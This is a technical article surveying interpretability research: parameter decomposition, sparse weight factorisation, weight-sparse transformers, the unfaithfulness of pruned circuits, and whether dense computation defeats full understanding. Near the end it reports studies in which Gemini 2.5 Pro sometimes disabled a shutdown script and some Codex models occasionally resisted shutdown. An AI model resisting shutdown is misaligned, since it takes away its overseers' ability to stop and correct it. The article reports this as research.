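The second row is expected, because the pieces add up almost exactly to the original weights. With only the important pieces running, the model performs about as well as it did an eighth of the way through its training. The roughly 9,800 pieces that count as unimportant at a given token together account for 0.22 nats, so they may form a population. Part of the gap may instead come from the training that produces the pieces, which never rewards good performance with exactly these pieces running. Bushnaq and colleagues say that adding this score to the training goal would make it almost perfect, but that the result would be easy to game and would show nothing about the model.

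In the transcoder tests, VPD added 0.32 to 0.42 nats across all the conditions. The best transcoders beat VPD when tested under the conditions they were trained on, but did far worse under the others.

The adversary can still break the decomposition. It moved the output probabilities by a divergence of 0.83 nats after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. So ablating some sets of supposedly unimportant pieces ruins the model. Bushnaq and colleagues want a more robust decomposition but say they don't know how much robustness is enough.

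### Attention algorithms spread across heads

Most pieces of the attention matrices have weight in several heads, because the matrices hold all six heads of a layer side by side. A head's attention score can be written as a sum over pairs of one query piece and one key piece. The second layer, numbered layer 1, uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, which makes 720 possible pairs.

One pair accounts for much of the attention to the previous token. Both its pieces are important on nearly every token (96.7 and 99.8 per cent). Researchers would normally credit this behaviour to head 1, which puts about 60 per cent of its attention on the previous token. But when Bushnaq and colleagues removed the pair's contribution from the attention scores, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head that had a substantial amount of it. The heads mostly read different information from those tokens,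 so they don't simply duplicate one another.

The same query piece combines with a second key piece, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, to direct attention to the most recent boundary in the text. Different heads attend to that boundary at different distances. In a third, more local behaviour, a query piece for verbs like "is" and "seems" pairs with key pieces for "it" and "there", mainly in head 3 but also in head 5.

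Looking back one token takes most of a layer's heads but only one pair of pieces. This directly supports the claim that the right units reveal sparsity, and unlike the class direction in Qwen, these units came from an automatic search. However, the layer may not be typical. It has only 848 pieces in use, compared with 1,943 to 3,709 in the others, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that their decomposition of it is "somewhat pathological".

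### Six pieces or 150

A prompt activates hundreds of pieces, but many of them are irrelevant to a particular prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers used two methods to optimise new importance values for this one output and find the pieces behind it. The first, like most circuit searches, tested the chosen pieces only with all the others off. The second required the prediction to hold under random and adversarial ablation of the others.

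| Prompt and prediction | Probability in the original model | Pieces, others simply off | Pieces, adversarial ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The princess lost", then "her" | 0.586 | 6 | 150 |
| "The prince lost", then "his" | 0.512 | 6 | 160 |
| "< u , v", then ">" | 0.547 | 14 | 158 |

The six pieces for the princess example have an appealing interpretation. Four carry something like "female" from "princess" to "lost" through attention in the last layer. The other two respond to the verb "lost" and raise the scores of pronouns. The same six also produce "her" for "The lady lost".

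With everything else off, the parts in the small graph give "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the original model's. Bushnaq and colleagues take this as a warning, because it means the graph leaves out pathways that favour other words and the parts that suppress those pathways. Under adversarial ablation, the probability falls below 0.0005.

The bracket prompt is a clearer example, because the researchers could compare the graph with the intact model. When they ablated the large graph's layer 1 attention outputs from the original model, the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.015. When they removed the same outputs from the graph and ran it with everything outside it turned off, the probability stayed at about 1. Someone using this standard faithfulness test would have wrongly concluded that the outputs were unnecessary, although the model needed them. With adversarial ablation,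 the probability fell to 0.021, close to the result in the intact model.

They believe the same problem affects any method that finds subnetworks by masking without an adversary, including the methods used in much of the research on circuits. Their large graphs aren't complete either, since adversarial ablation still lowers the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443 with all 150 pieces kept.

The large graphs may also include too many pieces. On a single prompt, the adversary can't share its ablations across many texts, so it can exploit noise peculiar to that prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this by letting it act only on pieces that were important somewhere in the original prompt. Still, a piece could enter the graph because removing it would give the adversary something to exploit, not because the model relies on it for the pronoun. Six pieces are enough to produce the word, but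 any estimate of how many the model really uses depends on how strong an adversary one considers reasonable. Even a graph of 150 pieces is large, and the researchers traced its main pathways without trying to understand all of it.

### Sparse factors without a second network

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (August 2026), Yan, Huang and colleagues look for sparsity in the connections instead. They approximate a weight matrix W by a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of A, with the matching row of B, forms a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. An MLP matrix in GPT-2 small has about 2.4 million weights, so at 90 per cent sparsity the two factors would have about 236,000 nonzero entries in total.

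The procedure alternates between improving A and improving B, and sets the smallest entries to zero each time. By default it minimises the error on a small sample of the model's real activity, so it doesn't use up entries on directions the model seldom uses. A variant uses only the weights. Neither version requires an importance network or a trained replacement.

Yan and colleagues then rank the units by their estimated effect on a task, keep the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to their average values. They compare methods only when the replacements predict text almost equally well before pruning. On tasks such as IOI and Greater-Than, they report that their circuits need fewer units and connections than those from transcoders or a modified VPD, with less than 1 per cent of the data. The models range from GPT-2 to a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters, which is about 400 times as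 large as the model Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed.

Most of these comparisons involved replacing only one MLP matrix, so the counts cover a small part of the model's computation. The tests also set ablated units to fixed values, either their averages or, in a repeat of the GPT-2 comparison, zero. Bushnaq and colleagues distrust such tests because they don't search for the most damaging combinations of ablations. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, but then had to retrain the nonzero values to predict text. A network retrained this way can recover its accuracy by a somewhat different method from the original's.

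As a control, they test an exact factorisation into dense factors. It computes the same thing as the original matrix, but they report that it doesn't give the same advantage in circuit size. So the size of a circuit can depend on the choice of units even when the computation is the same.

Sparse Weight Decomposition also differs from VPD in limiting how many connections each unit has, rather than how many pieces matter on each input. Nothing in its fitting stops every unit from being active at once, while in VPD each piece may involve every neuron.

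### Discovered or imposed

Goodfire's *Paper Summary* presents VPD as explaining a computation "in the model's own terms". This is partly justified, because every combination of pieces is a set of weights that the original network could have had, whereas a transcoder is a different type of network. But the training encourages sparsity. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, and a penalty pushes the importances down. The strength of this penalty was among the settings they had to tune most carefully. If it is too high, the decomposition reproduces the model badly, and if it is too low, too many pieces are active. The figure of 205 therefore reflects a chosen balance between sparsity and accuracy.

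In Sparse Weight Decomposition the choice is plainer still, since the researchers fix the number of nonzero entries before they begin.

A penalty alone would not explain all of Bushnaq and colleagues' results. When they repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many pieces available, the number in use hardly changed. If the method were creating narrow pieces just to lower the penalty, it should have used more of them when more were available, as the transcoders did. Only 2.7 per cent of the pieces in the smallest version had more than one match in the largest. Parameter decomposition has also recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models.

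Results from repeated runs are less reassuring. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the method from different random starts, matched each piece with its most similar counterpart in another run, and averaged the similarity, where 1 means the same direction. The directions that pieces write along scored 0.48, and the directions they read scored 0.52, compared with 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained layer by layer reached 0.81. The researchers are unsure how much this matters, and suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions instead of one true set of mechanisms. If they are right, it is too strong to claim that the model uses these particular 205 pieces, though it might still be true that about 205 pieces can describe it.

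A count of pieces also omits the computation that chooses them. The importance network reads the model's activity at every layer and position, including tokens after the one in question. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to describe. The adversary constrains the network's choices, because the pieces the network rules out must be removable in nearly any combination. But predicting which pieces matter on a new sentence would also require an account of how the network chooses them, which the list of pieces doesn't contain.

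Density may also remain inside the MLP layers, where VPD leaves the neurons as they are. In Newgas's dense network, for example, each input feeds the neurons through its own column of weights. With three inputs active, a decomposition into columns would use only three columns, but every neuron would still take part, and the difficulty is in explaining how the neurons combine those columns. Bushnaq and colleagues roughly measured how much their pieces interact at neurons. In the first layer, most pairs interacted weakly, but a small set of pieces interacted with almost all the others. They call this preliminary, and stress that their graphs trace influence but do not specify the function that turns one set of activations into the next.

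Editing the model tests the pieces without relying on the penalty. The researchers chose a piece that responds to the eyes of emoticons, such as a colon, and changed the direction it writes so that the model would add an "o" to make a surprised face. The edit worked with limited side effects and no training, which is good evidence that this piece does what its label describes. However, the researchers had picked this case because it looked easy, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better.

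Two further experiments would help show whether the method finds sparsity in the network or imposes it. The first is to vary the penalty and plot the loss against the number of important pieces. If the computation is sparse, the loss should drop close to the original model's at some modest number of pieces and then level off. If it is dense, the loss should keep falling slowly as pieces are added, and the 0.22 nats in the unimportant pieces are a hint of that. The second is to apply the method to a toy network trained on a task in which every input matters every time. The method should find that nearly all the pieces are important. If it instead returned a short list that passed the adversarial test, it would be producing sparsity that the network doesn't have.

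## Models trained to have few connections

Yan and colleagues rewrote a trained model's matrices as sparse ones. Researchers can also train a model to be sparse, so that its own neurons and weights may serve as the units of explanation. Gao and colleagues did this with small transformers trained on Python code and found circuits simple enough to draw in full on a whiteboard. Jacob Drori repeated the main experiments in 2026 and confirmed most of the reduction in circuit size, but he found that the extracted circuits can misrepresent what the models do.

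### Keeping one weight in a thousand

A weight-sparse transformer learns to predict the next token, as an ordinary one does. After every training step, Gao and colleagues keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They start with all the weights in use and steadily reduce the share they keep until about halfway through training. In some models, the final share is about one in 1,000. A weight at zero can return if a later update makes it large enough.

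Under this limit, a concept spread over more channels (coordinates) of the residual stream takes more weights to read. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron has a weight for every channel, so reading a concept stored across 500 channels takes no more weights than reading one stored in a single channel. In a weight-sparse model, a neuron that reads a concept from ten channels uses ten of its few weights. The usual model has 2,048 channels, compared with 768 in GPT-2 small. Gao and colleagues can widen it without adding nonzero weights, which gives the same number of connections more possible positions.

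One part of the model stays dense, a table that scores the next token from the current one alone. It has an entry for every pair of tokens, about 4.2 million. Gao and colleagues added it so that the sparse weights wouldn't have to store which tokens usually follow which.

To look for circuits, they wrote 20 tasks by hand, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model must work out whether a variable holds a set or a string to choose the operation that follows its name. The nodes in these circuits are far smaller than attention heads. Each is one neuron, one channel inside a head, or one residual channel that a layer reads or writes.

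Gao and colleagues extract circuits by pruning, a method much like DiscoGP that selects nodes instead of edges and reduces both the task error and the number of nodes. They fix nodes outside the circuit at their average values over ordinary training text. They take the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86 per cent for the right answer. For each model and task, they run the search 256 times with different settings. They rescale and shift the circuit's final scores because pruning leaves them badly calibrated, but they say it is unclear whether this step is principled.

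### Closing a quoted string

In Python, a string that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and a string that opens with a double mark must close with a double one. The circuit for choosing the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read the opening mark. The first, a detector, is positive for either kind of mark. The second, a classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
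2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query is positive and constant. At the end of the string, the head attends back to the opening mark and copies the classifier's value, which raises the score of the matching closing mark.

Suppose the text so far has 20 tokens, the opening mark has a match score of 5, and every other token has a score of 0. The head then puts e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + 19), or 89 per cent, of its attention on the opening mark. If the classifier is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the head writes +0.89 or −0.89 to the stream, whose sign determines the answer.

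Gao and colleagues tested the claim that the query is constant. Fixing it at one value for all training text raised the prediction loss by 0.000026 nats, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. Outside the task, one of the circuit's channels was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere, though Gao and colleagues picked this channel as an unusually clean example.

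The four parts of this circuit (two neurons and two attention channels) have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could understand these parts without starting from the quotation task. They are less hopeful about a second circuit, which determines whether to close one list or two. Its six channels have 283 edges, and the parts left out of their simplified account have another 1,217. They interpreted three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

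Gao and colleagues used the list circuit to make a prediction that they could check on the unpruned model. In the circuit, an attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head closes two lists if the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. The model should therefore close a long nested list as if it were flat, and it did. It also wrongly closed two lists when the researchers put an unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list. Ordinary dense models of similar capability also failed on long nested lists.

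### Counting edges and counting nodes

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicts ordinary code about equally well. On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer edges than the dense model's at any given task loss. Sparse weights would produce some of this difference even if the two models used the same number of parts. In a dense model, 50 neurons reading from 50 channels have 2,500 edges. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero and these weights fall at random, the same parts have only two or three edges.

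Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found a similar effect in vision transformers trained to classify images. Zhang removed 70 or 90 per cent of a trained model's weights, retrained the rest, and extracted a circuit for each of 100 image classes. The circuits had about a third as many weights as the original model's circuits after 70 per cent were removed, and about a ninth as many after 90 per cent. But they had slightly more nodes (15.6 to 15.9 per cent of the total, compared with 15.0 per cent before), so their smaller weight counts only reflected the weights missing from the whole model.

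Drori's replication counted nodes. He trained sparse and dense models on simple English stories and used three tasks:

- **Pronouns.** After a clause such as "when Rita went home", the model must choose "she".
- **A simplified IOI task.** After "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model must choose "him", which refers to the first person.
- **Questions.** The model must end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

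On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller. Training with sparse weights can thus reduce the number of parts as well as connections, but the amount depends on the task.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether their circuits are necessary. When they fixed each node in a circuit at its average activation and left the rest of the model running, performance on the task collapsed. The circuit therefore contains something the model needs but, as with the IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, a few essential parts could cause the whole collapse.

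### What pruning can invent

Drori then looked for signs that pruning produces circuits the model doesn't use. His first test used a nonsense task, in which "is" must follow a clause about a man and "when" must follow a clause about a woman. The model has no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95 per cent accuracy. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so pruning does extract learned behaviour more easily. But a 30-node circuit would look small and convincing to anyone who didn't know the task was nonsense. The necessity test would reject it, because removing the circuit from the intact model can't take away an ability the model never had. The test is less effective on real tasks, where a circuit can mix parts the model needs with parts that help only after pruning.

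Some circuits for the real tasks worked differently from the full model. In one pronoun circuit, all the attention nodes belong to one head. In the full model, that head attends strongly from the last token to the name. In the circuit, it attends equally to every token, because pruning removed the nodes that control attention. The circuit still works because its remaining value nodes are active on names and nearly inactive elsewhere.

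Individual nodes also changed roles. One node in an IOI circuit responds to female names after pruning, but to male names in the full model. Another, after pruning, detects whether the first person named is male or female and adjusts the score of "him", but in the full model its activity at the final token doesn't depend on that person's name. A third distinguishes questions from statements only after pruning. A researcher who interprets such a node from the pruned circuit will misjudge what it does in the full model.

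The IOI prompts used for pruning always named one man and one woman. A circuit can solve these by matching the pronoun to the first name, which is the right rule, or by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The rules disagree when both people have the same gender. On such prompts, one of Drori's models, with 3,072 channels, was right 81 per cent of the time, against 89 per cent on the original prompts, so it must rely mostly on the right rule. Drori ran pruning 100 times from different random starts and kept the 77 circuits that reached the usual loss. Many of them gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts. In these cases, pruning had found a shortcut that works on the prompts used for pruning but doesn't describe how the model behaves.

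Layer normalisation contributes to these problems because it rescales the residual stream to a standard length, and pruning shortens the stream. Suppose that ten nodes each add 1 unit in the direction of the right answer, and the whole stream has a length of 100. After rescaling to length 1, the ten nodes together contribute 10 ÷ 100, or 0.1. If pruning keeps one of these nodes and removes most of the rest of the stream, leaving a length of 5, that node contributes 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2. One node then appears to do better than all ten, which can make a dense computation look sparse. Dividing by the original length of 100 avoids this error and gives the single node a contribution of 0.01.

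When Drori froze the rescaling at its values in the full model, circuits at the same loss became much larger. On same-gender prompts, freezing improved the circuits of the model with 3,072 channels but worsened those of a model with 1,024 channels, so it doesn't fully solve the problem. Zhang limited the rescaling in a similar way. Without the limit, circuits from the dense vision model lost more accuracy than those from the sparsest pruned models, so pruning would have seemed to simplify the model.

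Drori limits his conclusion to the pruning method. He says his results provide little evidence about whether sparse training is promising, and he proposes repeating the comparison of sparse and dense models with a more faithful way of extracting circuits. He set omitted nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but later concluded that average values might have been more faithful. With average values, the pronoun circuit needed about 100 nodes.

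Gao and colleagues replace removed nodes with their averages, and they argue that disturbing irrelevant nodes should hurt a circuit far more often than it helps. That may be true of a typical disturbance, but a search over thousands of possible circuits will find the exceptions. They acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing, in which an irrelevant node must be replaceable by its value on any other text. The adversarial ablation that Bushnaq and colleagues use would also be a harder test for these circuits. The strongest results from Gao and colleagues don't depend on pruning. For example, they predicted from a circuit that the model would fail on long lists, and they observed this failure in the whole model.

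### Explaining one weight at a time

Because a weight-sparse model has few nonzero weights, researchers can study them individually, without choosing a task or extracting a circuit. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short rule could describe when a given weight matters. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 candidate rules for those places. Each rule is a small program that checks the current token and its neighbours, for example whether the token is "import" or "from".

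They score a rule with two further runs. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. The first run restores the weight only where the rule applies. If the loss is then 0.0002 above normal, this has recovered 80 per cent of the weight's effect. The second run restores the weight only where the rule doesn't apply. If the loss is then 0.0009 above normal, the remaining text accounts for 10 per cent of the effect. The score is the smaller of 80 per cent and 100 − 10 = 90 per cent. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 75 per cent and applies to no more than half of the text.

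The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed, in a sample from the MLP layers. In the strictest column, a weight passes only if its average score over ten new pieces of text is reliably high.

| Model | Same text the rule came from | One new piece of text | Ten new pieces, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
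| Dense, stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia 70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The reported share of interpretable weights depends on the test. The abstract gives 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models. A conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones, and these figures match the middle column. The fairest comparison is between the sparse and dense models from Drori's replication, because they have the same architecture and training text. Under the strict test, the sparse one has about six times as many interpretable weights. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

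A single neuron's weights can have different roles. One neuron in the Python model is active on numbers, and its nine nonzero input weights respond to different kinds of numbers, such as those with one, two or three digits. A weight in the quotation circuit matters when the text is still inside an open string. Rules based only on the current token scored −0.98 for this weight, but a rule that could use tokens up to eight positions back scored 0.83. Some of the weights that failed may have roles that these simple rules can't express.

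Still, 85 to 90 per cent of the nonzero weights in the sparse models failed the strict test. The method also shows whether a weight matters but not what it computes, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge. It removes one weight at a time, so a weight that matters only in combination with others would appear to have almost no effect. In dense models, removing a single weight rarely changes the loss much, as one would expect if these models spread each computation over many weights. The test can't show whether they do so because of superposition or because the computation itself is dense.

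### From a sparse model to a dense one

A small circuit in a weight-sparse model proves that the task has a sparse solution and that training can find it when the number of nonzero weights is limited. A dense model trained on the same text may solve the task another way, just as Newgas's network learned a dense solution even when it had enough neurons for a sparse one.

Gao and colleagues tried to connect dense and weight-sparse models directly with what they call bridges. They took an existing four-layer dense model and trained a weight-sparse model alongside it. Before each attention and MLP layer, one map translates the dense model's activity into the sparse model's, and another translates in the other direction. Besides predicting text, the training aims to make the translations accurate and to have each model reach the dense model's output when it starts partway through from the other's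 translated activity.

The researchers used the bridges to steer the dense model. In a double-quoted string, they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark to the value it has in a single-quoted string, and translated this change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. Changing a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The researchers chose both channels by hand and call the results preliminary.

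The steering shows that the dense model has a direction for the type of quotation mark and that its later layers respond to it, but not how the model computes the type. The bridges match activity between layers, so a dense layer could use hundreds of neurons for something the sparse layer does with two. Gao and colleagues also report that the sparse and dense models do badly on the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models with different random starts do. But any two models trained on the same text should do badly on the same tokens, whatever their mechanisms. The shared failure on long lists is better evidence of a shared mechanism because it is a specific mistake, although a different way of counting brackets could also fail on long lists.

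In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) further trained dense models with a penalty on every link through which one token attends to another, while holding the prediction loss near its original value. GPT-2 kept 0.22 per cent of its attention links, with a target loss of 3.50 compared with 3.48 originally. The 7-billion-parameter model OLMo kept 0.44 per cent, with a target of 2.29 compared with 2.25. Circuits that explain 90 per cent of a behaviour had up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges than before.

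Most of the original attention links were therefore unnecessary for the models' overall performance. But the method leaves the MLP layers dense, and retraining may have taught the models new ways to do the same tasks. Zhang suggests that training can reorganise a computation to be sparse, whereas pruning only deletes weights from a computation that a dense model has learned. If that is right, the small circuits in the retrained models are only weak evidence about how the original models compute.

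*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, of which at most eight can be active at a token. It then trained a dense layer to imitate one of these sparse layers, and each dense neuron ended up mixing about 150 sparse ones. This is a working example of the hypothesis that a dense network imitates a larger sparse one. The researchers know the sparse network in this case because they built it first, but nobody has such a reference for a layer that was dense from the start.

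The sparsely active model also had small circuits. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons reproduced at least 95 per cent of the probability the model assigned to its answer, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. Korznikov and colleagues set all other neurons to zero, the method that made Drori's circuits smaller. Each circuit had to reproduce the model's prediction of only one token on one prompt.

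### Reading the cost in capability

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar capability, according to Gao and colleagues. Skeptics of small circuits can take this as evidence that dense models benefit from their many connections. When Gao and colleagues made a model of fixed size sparser, its predictions got worse, and the weights it lost may have made many small contributions that a sparse circuit can't replace. Training on more text also improved predictions but generally made the pruned circuits larger. A dense model with the same loss as one of these sparse models is weak, so comparing the two gives little evidence about what stronger dense models do.

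People who think a dense model packs a much larger sparse network into a small space predict that unpacking it would require a much larger model. Gao and colleagues found that widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its predictions and its circuits. In the models of Korznikov and colleagues, the increase in width needed was moderate. Their fit implies that keeping the same loss while reducing the active neurons per layer from 64 to 8 requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide. Their main sparse model had eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model it matched.

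Much of the inefficiency of models with sparse weights comes from hardware and training methods. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units built for multiplying dense matrices are about 16 times as fast as the units that can skip scattered zeros. The training method also updates every weight at each step before discarding most of them, and it leaves many neurons that never become active. Better engineering could reduce the inefficiency, though Gao and colleagues expect that irregularly sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones.

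The amount of extra computing power that sparse models need therefore can't show how dense ordinary models are. How fast it grows with scale would be more informative. If the extra width and the size of the circuits grow slowly as models improve, sparse solutions probably exist for harder tasks too, but if they grow quickly, sparse solutions may exist only for simple tasks. So far, Gao and colleagues have struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this as a limit. Gao and colleagues haven't established whether the obstacle is training or the tasks, and they think more capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

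## What dense computation would mean for interpretability's goals

If capable models do some things in ways that have no simple description, this would hinder some of interpretability's goals more than others. Those goals include understanding a whole network, explaining one behaviour, predicting behaviour on new inputs, editing a behaviour without side effects, and detecting hidden reasoning and bad intent. Understanding a whole network depends most on sparsity, and detecting intent may not depend on it at all.

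### Understanding a whole network

Leo Gao of OpenAI, whose team trained the weight-sparse transformers, defends full understanding as a goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay from December 2025. He argues that a model's outward behaviour often isn't enough to tell what it is doing, for example whether it is scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. He compares testing from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which is a slower way to find wrong assumptions than using a debugger. He also expects future AI to look very different from current models, and argues that developers who found a safety method by trial and error can't judge which changes would break it, because they don't know why it works.

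Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think this goal is probably out of reach. They class AI models with the weather, living things and minds as complex systems, which have a huge number of parts joined by countless weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't study the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists study the mind by adding up neurons. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte, a billion times less. They argue that if a kilobyte were enough, nobody would have needed such a large model. They also warn that a summary loses the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where risks often arise.

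If a network's computation is dense, one paragraph probably can't explain it, but one paragraph can't explain an operating system either, and people understand those by reading the code in parts. Much of what a language model knows probably also resembles a database, such as a table linking athletes to their sports, and a person can understand how a lookup works without learning every row. Density is a bigger obstacle to understanding the rules that combine this knowledge. If those rules are thousands of unrelated heuristics whose effects add up, a person who reads a few of them learns little about their combined effect.

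A commenter on Leo Gao's essay raises a similar difficulty. To answer even one question about a model with certainty, a researcher must show that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns the answer, which requires an account of the whole network. The commenter used to hope that good approximate arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because of self-repair and attention heads that push against the right answer.

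Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the assumption behind the ambitious programme. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They call it a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed without it. On their account, an explanation is a compression that helps someone understand, so a zip file, which only compresses, is not an explanation. Dense computation alone would not refute the principle, because a network with thousands of active parts can still have a short description. The principle would fail if the only accurate descriptions were too long or too strange for people to follow.

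Machines could write and check descriptions that are too long for a person to work through. Leo Gao proposes a suitable test for explanations of features. It replaces a feature's real activity with the activity predicted from the explanation, and the explanation passes if the model performs as well as before, so nobody has to read it. A library of such explanations would let people look up any part of a network, but they would depend on another system to work out how the parts combine. This would fall short of the full human understanding that the commenter has in mind.

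### The last few per cent of performance

If a computation is dense, an explanation recovers performance slowly as it grows, and people disagree about how much it must recover. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue between researchers, one participant argues that the threshold for large models is about 99 per cent. Suppose a crude baseline has a prediction loss of 7 nats, a strong model has a loss of 2.0 and a weaker model has a loss of 2.1. The weaker model makes 4.9 of the strong model's 5 nats of improvement, or 98 per cent. An explanation that recovers 98 per cent of the strong model's performance might therefore cover only what the weaker model can also do, and one that recovers 90 per cent could miss everything that makes the strong model dangerous. The participant roughly estimates that GPT-4 would fall to the level of GPT-3.5 if it lost about 2 per cent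 in this sense.

The explanations discussed in the dialogue fell far below that threshold. Induction heads do the copying in the Pythia models, and the participants guessed that code for the copying rule alone would recover 10 to 20 per cent of what these heads contribute. One of the best accounts was of head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, the head in the three-edge IOI circuit. Researchers recovered 77 per cent of its effect by assuming that it lowers the scores of words already in the text, but only 30 to 40 per cent with a more specific account.

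Another participant doubted that 99 per cent is the right standard, because the differences that matter for safety may lie in a few crucial places that researchers can study directly. But they also expected models to be "a big stack of boring heuristics" and said that a 99 per cent requirement would make the field look much less promising. This disagreement matters more if computation is dense, because the last few per cent would then be the hardest to explain.

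Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team concluded that complete reverse-engineering was not its best use of time. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published in December 2025, lists obstacles including superposition, self-repair, and models that work through many steps and use outside tools. It also reports that sparse autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of going away. Larger autoencoders reveal new concepts in what used to be error, so the team thinks the error isn't just interference from superposition.

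The team's overall view is that networks have some legible structure, which shows the main factors behind a behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. It attributes the field's successes to the legible structure and is willing to ignore the tail or bound its effect. This view resembles the ablation results, in which a small circuit recovers most of a score and thousands more parts recover the rest. The team says its change of direction doesn't depend on the view being right.

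Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team now measures its work on proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that track progress towards a safety goal, and it counts ambitious reverse-engineering as "one bet among several". In September 2025, Rob Wiblin had already reported, in his introduction to an interview with team lead Neel Nanda, that Nanda thought the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability was "probably dead".

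### Explaining one behaviour

Explaining one behaviour on a narrow range of inputs requires much less. If the behaviour has many weak causes, a researcher can't give a short list of parts that are each necessary, but may still be able to describe a group of parts by what they do together, as with the heads that read labels in Qwen.

Some model behaviour can be explained without examining the model's internals. The DeepMind team studied a case where Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that the machine would shut down before the work was finished. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, which could look like an attempt at self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that the model seemed confused about which instruction came first. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.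 They didn't need to trace the many weak contributions inside Gemini, because changing the prompt was enough to distinguish confusion from defiance.

This explanation may not hold for other models. The DeepMind researchers note that Palisade, a research organisation, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. They could only guess at the reason because they had no access to those models' internals.

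### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Predicting what a network will do requires an account that still holds when the input changes. Small circuits often don't meet this requirement, even when the computation isn't dense. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which researchers spent months finding a group of parts involved in one task. Those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly, so other parts must also have been involved.

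Dense computation would weaken guarantees about a model's behavior more than predictions of its typical behavior. If the weak parts that an explanation leaves out vary independently, their effects mostly cancel and the prediction holds. But some unusual input might make them all push towards an unsafe answer, much as an adversary can choose ablations that all push one way. Statistics on ordinary text would support predictions of typical behavior, but they couldn't rule out such an input. Hendrycks and Hiscott use weather forecasting as a model for their approach, and forecasts are useful without such guarantees.

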